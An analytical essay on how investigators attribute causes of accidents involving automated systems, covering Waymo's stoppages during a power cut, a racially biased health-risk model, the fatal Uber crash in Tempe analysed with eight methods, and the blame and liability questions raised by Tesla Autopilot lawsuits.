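Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", found that they worked in smaller outages, and is now refining them "to match our current scale". It therefore probably assumed that requests would arrive no faster than agents could answer them. With a small fleet, that may have been true even in a large power cut. The fleet then grew while the checks stayed the same, an example of asynchronous evolution.

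Such an assumption can look sound until demand exceeds what the agents can handle. Suppose they can answer ten requests a minute. At nine requests a minute, few cars wait long, but at fifteen, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, the last of them for a quarter of an hour. Stopped cars also block other cars. This fits Waymo's statement that it had no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours, though the firefighters at the substation evidently had some trouble with a Waymo.

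A shortage of agents may not be the whole explanation. If Waymo already had its 70 or so agents on duty in December, and each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered 8,400 an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. The 30 seconds is a guess, and the same agents had to serve other cities, but agents may have been available while requests were routed to them poorly. Smith speculates along these lines in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen inadequate systems in the industry for sorting and assigning requests once they exceed capacity, and he noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents would have needed to free them in the right order.

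Koopman, speaking to Fortune (2025), called the stoppages an "operational management failure" and said they did not look like a software failure in the cars. His view is compatible with a wrong assumption, because the people who chose the size of the fleet were in the best position to notice that the checks no longer suited a fleet of that size. Waymo's description of the outage as a "novel challenge" is harder to accept. San Francisco replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes "will happen", and Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable.

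The city also had an earlier warning about a related assumption, that Waymo's hotline for emergency services could cope with many problems at once. On 8 June 2025, emergency dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. On the day of the power cut they made 31 calls, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. If Waymo had treated the June calls as a leading indicator, it might have added staff or a better queue before December.

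After the power cut, Waymo set up an alert for sudden increases in requests from cars about dark traffic signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the context to send fewer requests. The alert is close to what Leveson recommends, but it would be more convincing if Waymo had published the level that triggers it and the action that follows. The alert also triggers only once requests are climbing. Waymo could get an earlier warning by calculating, each time it adds cars, how long the queue of requests would be if a third of a city lost power.

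Later events suggest that dark signals were part of a wider problem. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. The causes may differ, but a better rule for dark signals would not have prevented either incident. The wider problem may be the assumption that cars get into difficulty one at a time.

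### Spending as a measure of medical need

The power cut exposed an assumption that had probably once been true, but the American health-care model that used treatment costs as a proxy for illness relied on an assumption that was false from the start.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a risk-scoring model at a large teaching hospital, using records for about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 white patients. The model did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra care. The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score, using the number of chronic conditions as one measure of how ill they were.

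At the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The model was built to predict costs, and it did so about equally accurately for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The researchers calculated that if the hospital had selected equally ill patients at the same rate, the Black share of automatic selections would have risen from about 18% to 47%. They then worked with the model's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

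Cost seemed a reasonable objective even to developers who were worried about bias, because sicker people do generally cost more. The mistake was assuming that this relationship was the same for everyone. A monitor for distribution shift would probably not have detected the problem, because the same inequality was present in the training data and in the hospital. The comparison the researchers made would have detected it, and much of the data for it was already in the hospital's records. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health, since patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the study may have underestimated the gap.

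### Whether every accident is a false assumption

Any accident can easily be described as the result of a wrong assumption. The batch reactor's engineers assumed that freezing the controls was safe, and the school district in Baltimore County assumed that a principal would notice a cancelled alert. Leveson's safety-critical assumptions include that managers are fulfilling their responsibilities, and even that hazards will not occur in a properly designed and operated system. Her list is so broad that every accident involves a false assumption by definition. That breadth suits a monitoring programme, which should miss as little as possible, but it makes the list useless for distinguishing one kind of cause from another.

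The category becomes informative if investigators limit it to beliefs that meet three conditions. The belief should concern conditions that the person relying on it did not control, and it should be specific enough that somebody could have found it false before the loss. Investigators should also be able to show that the existing controls would have worked if the belief had been true. "Freezing the controls is safe" does not qualify because it is a judgement about the engineers' own rule, so the reactor still lacked a constraint. "The system will cope in an emergency" does not qualify because it is too vague to test as stated. The belief that equally ill patients cost the same whatever their race does qualify. It was a claim about American health care that the hospital could have checked, and if it had been true, the scores would have treated equally ill patients alike.

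How to classify Waymo's failure depends on whose assumption it was. The engineers who wrote the confirmation rule probably did not decide how many cars the company would run, so for them the volume of requests was an outside condition. The managers who expanded the fleet did control that volume, so for them the failure looks more like a control flaw, because they changed one part of the system without checking the part that depended on it.

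It may also be unclear whether anybody held the assumption. Investigators often infer it from the design after the loss, when it is easy to credit engineers with a belief they never considered. A record made before the loss is much better evidence. The TCAS specification, for example, gives a traffic density that anyone can compare with actual traffic. Without a similar figure from Waymo, outsiders can't tell whether its engineers chose a limit that the fleet outgrew or never considered one. If they never considered one, a missing constraint would be the more accurate finding, since nobody had limited how many cars could be waiting for an answer at once.

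## One fatal crash analysed with eight methods

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Few accidents involving an AI-enabled system are as well documented. Federal investigators published the car's log of how its software had classified her, and a human factors researcher analysed the crash with eight methods. The case therefore gives some idea of how much an attribution depends on the facts and how much on the method.

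### The crash

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of a 20-month investigation. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, while an operator sat behind the wheel to watch it and take over in an emergency.

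At 9:58 p.m. the car was on its second lap and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Herzberg was wheeling a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
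| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though she was partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

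The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects of that type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object.

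The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted that Herzberg would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her movement, but it never classified her as one. In one passage, the NTSB says this was because she was not at a crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross there, and that identifying objects is difficult for any such system.

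The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress hard braking for one second at that point, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After that second, the software calculated whether it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. These capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If it could not avoid a collision, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, but not to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator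 took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at the 7-metre limit from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 20–30 mph, depending on how quickly the braking built up. Even a slight delay in the car's arrival might have mattered. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that Herzberg was 2.1 feet short of clearing the car.

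The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a motorised dummy.

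### The operator and the company

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her last downward look began six seconds before impact and lasted five. According to records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the test system's tablet, but its log contains no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

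Uber prohibited operators from using hand-held phones at the wheel. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* mentions posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe that read "It can wait." The operator had signed a general promise to follow the company's rules, but Uber had no record that she had acknowledged the phone policy itself.

Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. In autumn 2017 the company had also cut each car's crew from two people to one, after a new tablet made it easier to note unusual events. The second person had been another observer, and had probably also made it harder to watch television. Uber had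 a technical team for system safety, but nobody was solely responsible for assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It named three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works). It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

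This statement covers the software's design only through the words "risk assessment", although several of the report's 19 findings criticise that design. Yet the evidence gives no particular reason to single out the operator. The crash would probably not have happened if she had been watching the road, if the Volvo's own braking had been on, or if the software had been better at predicting where people walk. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept using an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this test itself, on software it had changed after the crash, so the result deserves some caution, but the margin is large.

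The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Some would call the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she only partly controlled, but who takes the blame is a separate question from what caused the crash.

### Eight ways to draw the same crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton (2019) applied eight methods to the Tempe crash so that readers could compare the results. He did the study for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity that was preparing a government-funded trial of road crash investigation. The study appeared before the NTSB's final report, so he relied on the short preliminary report and the press, and some of his details turned out to be wrong. For example, he describes the street as unlit, whereas NTSB investigators found that the streetlights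 would have made Herzberg visible to the operator.

Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) gives each actor a row on a chart, with time running from left to right. The analyst places each action, connects related actions with arrows, and works backwards from the end to check for gaps. Stanton's chart starts with the car leaving the garage and ends with the operator switching off her phone. It shows her intermittent glances at the road, the software's misclassification, the disabled braking and Herzberg ignoring a no-crossing sign. The chart leaves out management and regulators, so it can show that the Volvo's braking was off but not the company pressures behind that decision.

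A fault tree starts with the loss at the top and branches down into its causes. Where branches join at an AND gate, all of the causes had to occur, and at an OR gate any one was enough. An analyst can work out from the tree which combinations of failures would produce the loss.

Stanton's tree has three main branches: Herzberg crossed at an unsuitable place, the automatic braking did not activate, and the operator intervened too late. The lower levels include the drugs, a brick path on the median that looked like a crossing, a small unlit sign, the eight-hour shifts and the lack of a warning to the operator. Because the tree describes a real event, it has only AND gates. Read strictly, this means every item was necessary, so a lit sign would have saved Herzberg's life, but nobody has shown that it would have.

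A bow-tie diagram has a hazardous event in the middle, the threats that might cause it on the left, and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers on either side of the event should prevent it or limit the harm. Stanton chose "Failure to detect pedestrian" as the central event. His threats include the distracted operator, the intoxicated pedestrian and the disabled Volvo system, and his failed barriers include road signs, training and laws on distracted driving. Given the final report, the central event looks like a poor choice, because the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to predict where she was going.

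HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme, turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a checklist, first designed for aviation. The analyst sorts failures into four levels: organisational influences, supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Stanton listed Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme under organisational influences, and the number of tasks given to one operator under supervision. The preconditions included the median, the disabled braking and the misclassification, and the unsafe acts were those of Herzberg and the operator. A fixed list makes it easier to compare many crashes, but this one has no level for government. Some later versions add one.

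FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, assumes that performance always varies and that ordinary variations can combine to cause an accident. The analyst describes each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control, then examines how the functions affect one another. Stanton found that seven of 13 functions had departed from what safe operation required. Herzberg did not read the sign, find a safe place to cross or check for traffic. On the car's side, the problems were in classifying obstacles, warning the operator, monitoring the road and controlling the vehicle. FRAM suits gradual interactions between people adapting to their work, but it seems an odd fit for braking that Uber had deliberately switched off.

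An analyst using EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) draws three networks: one of tasks, one of the people and devices involved, and one of the information they use. For a past accident, the analyst also marks the nodes that performed poorly. Stanton marked nine of 16 tasks, five of 19 people and devices, and eight of 26 pieces of information. The networks show that many things went wrong with information at once, but an investigator can't tell from a count of poorly performing nodes which ones mattered.

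AcciMap, which Rasmussen introduced in 1997, arranges decisions and events by level, from government down to equipment, and uses arrows to show how they influenced one another. Stanton began with a map of the actors at eight levels, with international bodies at the top. His AcciMap includes the lack of technical standards for automated vehicles and the race to release the first one. It also shows Uber's dispute with California over permits and the Arizona governor's encouragement to test in his state instead. The lower levels show Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's automatic braking, its use of one operator per car, and the events on the road. Stanton used the AcciMap to make recommendations for every level, such as requiring permits, carrying two operators and leaving the car's own safety systems on. Uber had already made the last two changes when it resumed testing in December 2018.

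STAMP-CAST also covers every level from international bodies to the road, but it classifies each failure as a type of control flaw. Stanton's analysis lists several: Volvo had allowed Uber to disable the car's safety system, governments had no rules for testing automated vehicles, and Uber's training did not guard against phone use. It also includes the police, because they had not detected that Herzberg was under the influence of drugs. This is a weak use of the method, since by the same reasoning the police contributed to every crash that involves an intoxicated person.

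Stanton concluded from his STAMP-CAST diagram that the failures had to do "mainly with control rather than feedback". This is hard to defend, because the final report describes two feedback problems. Uber rarely looked at its recordings of operators, and its software didn't tell the operator about the emergency until it was too late. The published analysis consists only of a labelled control structure and a short summary. It leaves out CAST's examination of each controller in turn, the step most likely to have raised questions about feedback.

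### What the methods shared, and how Stanton rated them

In all eight analyses, Stanton mentions the disabled Volvo braking, the operator's inattention and Herzberg's choice of where to cross, but not the one-second suppression of braking, the discarded tracking history or the software's failure to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. The choice of method affected how far up the hierarchy he looked, but no method supplied technical facts missing from his sources. He also wrote that the car's computer had called for the Volvo's braking and got no response, whereas the NTSB found that Uber's own system had suppressed braking, as designed. This changes the remedy, because reconnecting the Volvo's brakes would not have changed Uber's suppression rule.

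Three human factors experts rated the methods: Stanton himself, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level of the system. The raters also checked the methods against seven principles of accident causation from Rasmussen's work, such as that accidents have many contributing factors. AcciMap met six. The exception was the principle that performance can drift from safe to unsafe over time. Stanton says it is perhaps no surprise that Rasmussen's method did well against Rasmussen's principles. Some of the other ratings were:

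| Method | Suitability for road crashes | Evidence of reliability | Ease of use | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Bow-tie | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| EAST | Low | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Fault tree | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| FRAM | Low | Not applicable | Low | High |
| HFACS | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
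| STAMP-CAST | High | Not applicable | Low | High |
| STEP | High | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Stanton recommended AcciMap for the British trial. Its main advantages over STAMP-CAST were speed, ease of use and some evidence of reliability. Unlike STAMP-CAST, AcciMap had no built-in classification of causes, and Stanton advised developing one so that investigators could compare crashes.

The raters don't seem to have favoured their own work, because all three had written a book about EAST and still rated it poorly for road crashes. But the panel was small, its three experts often work together, and the study gives only one rating per item without showing whether they disagreed. Their ratings also cannot replace tests of whether separate analysts using the same method identify the same causes.

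The recommendation makes sense for police forces that have to analyse many crashes with limited training. It is less convincing for a novel system such as Uber's, where an investigator might reasonably spend several weeks on a single crash. AcciMap shows that one decision influenced another but does not prompt the analyst to ask what information a controller lacked. In Tempe, asking that could have led an analyst to the unwatched recordings and the missing alert.

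### Sorting the NTSB's findings

The NTSB did not use STAMP, but an analyst can still sort its findings into the three categories. A first attempt might look like this:

| What the NTSB found | Controller | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The design ruled out hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact | Driving software | Missing constraint |
| Arizona had no process for approving tests with an operator in the car | State government | Missing constraint |
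| The software discarded an object's history when it reclassified it | Driving software | Control flaw |
| The operator watched a show despite the phone ban | Operator | Control flaw |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings of operators | Uber's managers | Control flaw |
| The software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Software designers | Wrong environmental assumption |
| The design relied on an attentive operator | Software designers | Wrong environmental assumption |

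The entry about crosswalks is probably the easiest to dispute. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. So at least part of the company knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. If the designers also knew and left this out of the software, the software lacked a constraint. If nobody told them, there was a control flaw in how managers passed information between teams. Macrae cites several reports of poor communication between operators and developers, which supports the second possibility, but the evidence does not establish what the designers believed.

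Correcting the software's assumption about crosswalks might not have saved Herzberg, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian and a rule about where pedestrians cross would not have applied. Keeping her earlier positions would have shown an object moving steadily across the road, however the software classified it. Discarding those positions therefore looks like the more important flaw, although the assumption about crosswalks is easier to explain and criticise. Uber corrected both after the crash.

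The braking rule is also hard to classify, because Uber's engineers had evidently thought about hard braking and decided to limit it. The company could argue that it required the operator to brake in an emergency, and that she violated this constraint. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system still under development, because false alarms are expected, but it objects that Uber did this while also removing other safeguards.

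The company's argument is at most partly right, because the software relied on the operator to respond to the emergency but did not alert her to it. An operator checking the tablet for a legitimate reason would also have received no alert. "Missing constraint" therefore better describes the software's part, as long as the term does not imply that nobody had considered the matter.

As with Waymo's confirmation checks, the category for the operator's inattention depends on which controller is being analysed. It was a control flaw for Uber's managers, who chose the crews, but for the software's designers it fell under wrong assumptions, because they had assumed an attentive operator. The managers had cut the crews to one person and had caught 18 operators using phones, so they had reason to doubt that operators would stay attentive and the means to check.

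The NTSB calls the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and research supports the view that people are poor at monitoring reliable machines. But her television show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., more than 20 minutes before the car started the autonomous stretch that ended in the crash. She seems more likely to have decided in advance to watch it than to have gradually lost attention, though having completed the route 73 times may have made the decision seem harmless. An alarm that sounds when an operator looks away would help in either case, but rest breaks would do little to prevent planned viewing.

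Arizona required companies that tested with an operator in the car to follow ordinary traffic laws and little else. It did not ask how they would deal with inattentive operators. It is fairly safe to call this a missing constraint, but it is uncertain whether a permit process would have prevented the crash, because Uber could have submitted its phone ban and training programme, and both would have looked adequate on paper.

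### Macrae's five domains of risk

Macrae analysed the crash again, using 48 documents from the NTSB, Uber and the press. He labelled everything in them that seemed relevant, grouped the labels into patterns and compared these with existing theories of accidents. The result is a framework of five domains of risk, which he calls SOTEC after their initials:

- Structural risks come from how the parts of a system depend on one another. When the software failed to classify Herzberg, for example, it could not predict her path, which in turn delayed any response.
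- Organisational risks come from how people manage and supervise the work. Uber had no formal safety management system and had removed the second operator.
- Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do, such as the loss of tracking history.
- Epistemic risks come from gaps in what people know about the system. According to press reports, Uber took days to review some serious near misses.
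- Cultural risks come from shared values and beliefs. Uber's leaders reportedly put great weight on the number of miles its cars drove themselves.

The press reports add possible reasons for decisions that the NTSB describes mainly in technical terms. In November 2017, Uber reportedly introduced a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later engineers removed emergency braking from the driving system. Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because of false alarms. Both accounts could be true, since false alarms would make a ride unpleasant, but they suggest different remedies. Better sensors would reduce false alarms, while only managers could change a target that rewarded smooth rides in a test car.

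These reports often rely on unnamed employees, some of whom may have had grievances. Macrae describes his framework as provisional because it rests on one crash. Its domains also overlap a good deal. He lists the one-second suppression as structural because it let the situation get worse, as organisational because the operator received no alert, and as technological because it made the car slower to respond. This overlap helps someone looking for things to investigate, but makes the framework unsuitable for deciding between rival attributions. A company and its critics could agree on all five domains and still disagree about who should have done what.

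The epistemic domain adds the most to STAMP, although Leveson's list already includes delayed feedback. Macrae argues that an organisation should not run an experimental system faster than it can learn from what happens. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe, and one manager reportedly complained that the fleet was producing more incidents than staff could review. A few days before the crash, the same concern led to a recommendation not to drive the cars "more than is necessary". A fleet-size limit tied to the backlog of unreviewed incidents would be a constraint that managers could check every morning.

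## Human error, blame and legal responsibility

The NTSB listed the operator's inattention first among the causes of the Tempe crash, and Arizona prosecutors charged her but not Uber. Leveson thinks that an inquiry that stops at the operator usually stops too soon, and that analysts who want to prevent accidents should leave blame out. Courts don't have that option, because they must decide who pays for a loss and sometimes who deserves punishment. The lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot show how hard these decisions are when a person and a program shared control of the car.

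### The argument against blame

Leveson's first premise is that people's behaviour depends on the system they work in. *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* illustrates this with a Tu-204 airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots believed the reversers were deploying as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner, which would have been right on almost any other landing. Instead, the added power pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

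Context clearly affects behaviour, but Leveson's stronger claim that operator error is "a symptom, not a cause" needs evidence from the particular case. The claim seems easier to support for the Moscow pilots, who were trying to stop their aircraft, than for the Tempe operator, who was watching television.

Her second premise is that a finding of operator error ends the inquiry early. Operators appear in nearly every chain of events, so an investigator can nearly always pick something they did as the cause. After enough such findings, people come to believe that operators cause most accidents, and the next investigator starts with the operator. Organisations then dismiss or retrain the person, add automation or write stricter procedures, but leave in place the design that made the error likely.

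Leveson applies this to the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's chief executive described the pilots and MCAS as links in a chain of events that a software fix could break. Leveson agrees that the software needed fixing but asks why the events occurred, including whether competition from Airbus affected managers' decisions and why MCAS had no backup sensor. She was writing before the accident reports came out and says that she was speculating. Kroll and colleagues later supported her suspicion about commercial pressure, writing that it led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. They also write that Boeing offered regulators the system's record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

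Some people defended the aircraft by pointing out that other pilots had overcome the same design flaws. Leveson replies that the same reasoning would imply that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, since many smokers never get it.

She concludes that an analysis meant to prevent accidents should not assign blame. Her two premises don't quite establish this, because an analyst could blame the pilot and still keep asking questions. The argument also needs the claim that blame makes it harder to find out what happened. That claim has good practical support, since people who expect punishment tend to say less. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) recommends a "just culture", in which an organisation encourages staff to report incidents without fear of blame. The case is weaker when the evidence is a car's log,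 which records the same data whether or not anyone will be blamed.

### Causing a loss and answering for it

Ryan Conmy and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "responsible" using a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, which both people and machines can do. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame, and legal responsibility usually means having to pay compensation or face punishment. Hart also included the mental capacity to be blamed or held liable, which Ryan Conmy and colleagues assume machines currently lack.

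In one example, an automated car misses a stop sign because its training images came from a database of more than 100,000 road signs, some of which were mislabelled. The database's curators contributed causally to the accident, but they never intended it for safety-critical use, so it may be fairer to blame the engineers who chose it. Whether anyone must pay damages is a separate question. A CAST analysis covers only causal and role responsibility. It can therefore find that a driver, a manufacturer and a regulator all contributed without implying that all three deserve blame.

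People often skip these distinctions after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person who only partly controlled a system can take the blame for its failure, protecting the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her first case is Three Mile Island, where operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency cooling pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

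The idea is a useful warning, including about suppliers who blame users for what an AI agent does. But it applies only if the person had little control, which an analyst has to show in each case.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The system did not recognise the danger, so it neither slowed the car nor gave an alert, and the driver did not react either.

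In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed first the truck driver's failure to give way, then the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop attending to the road for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. Autopilot monitored drivers through the steering wheel, which the NTSB found was "not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement".

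In 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems outside the conditions the systems were designed for. It also recommended that they find better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention, but Tesla did not respond to either recommendation.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares this crash with the one in Tempe. Journalists had concentrated on the engineering failures. Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. Raji and Dobbe argue that such failures were to be expected because both companies were in effect testing on public roads. They say the NTSB's findings on probable cause focused instead on the lack of adequate safety measures.

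In its probable cause statements for the Tempe and Williston crashes, the NTSB blamed neglected safeguards more than technical malfunction, but it blamed individuals first. Neither statement names the software's failure to recognise what was in front of the car, and both criticise weak safeguards. Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared the official cause in Tempe to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture", but the NTSB ranked this behind the operator's distraction. At Williston, it also put the drivers' errors ahead of the car's design.

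Raji and Dobbe also suggest more generally that reports hardly ever attribute such accidents to a malfunction. They base this on a few cases they chose as illustrations, which are weak evidence of how often reports do so.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Three years after the Williston crash, another Model S on Autopilot killed someone outside the car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving near Key Largo on a road where Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph, but he was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured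 her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Their claims, and the reply that Tesla (2025) gave after the trial, were roughly these:

| Issue | The plaintiffs | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Where Autopilot works | Tesla let drivers use it on roads that its own manual ruled out, though General Motors already blocked this in its system | McGee knew the road and would have crashed with or without a block |
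| Checking the driver | McGee had 23 lockouts for inattention in three months and could restart Autopilot by briefly parking | The car detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| Braking and alarms | The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning and did not brake | The detections came from software that only collected data, and no 2019 car would have stopped |
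| Instructions | Tesla's warnings were inadequate, and the manual was hard to use on a touchscreen | McGee never read the manual, and messages on the screen told him to stay in control |

Tesla said in a statement published by WYSU (2025) that the crash was "caused by a distracted driver" and "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". Tesla also argued that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, but both sides agreed that he never pressed it more than 20% of the way and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether emergency braking was still available. The evidence of an override was clearer in a separate Texas crash, where the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

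Tesla's point about McGee's hands helps the plaintiffs more than Tesla. Autopilot treated hands on the wheel as a sign of attention, and McGee kept a hand on the wheel while he felt around for his phone. The sensor detected his hand correctly, but the system's process model of the driver was still wrong, which in STAMP's terms is inadequate feedback. The NTSB had warned after Williston that this could happen.

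The 23 lockouts are evidence of another control flaw. Tesla had a record of McGee's misuse and did little to restrict him. The rule about which roads were suitable was also in the manual, but the software didn't enforce it. Tesla could answer that the driver is the controller who enforces such rules in a driver-assistance system, and industry guidance at the time did leave that decision to the driver. That answer is reasonable for drivers in general, but weak for someone the car had already locked out 23 times.

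McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. He admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash and that he knew it was his job to stop at the sign. But he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Judge Beth Bloom relied on that testimony when she let the case go to trial, ruling that his admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

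### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who was not a defendant. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, so more than four-fifths of the total did not depend on Tesla's 33% share of responsibility.

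A jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the plaintiff in that case was the driver, who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could not say that they had accepted the risk of using Autopilot.

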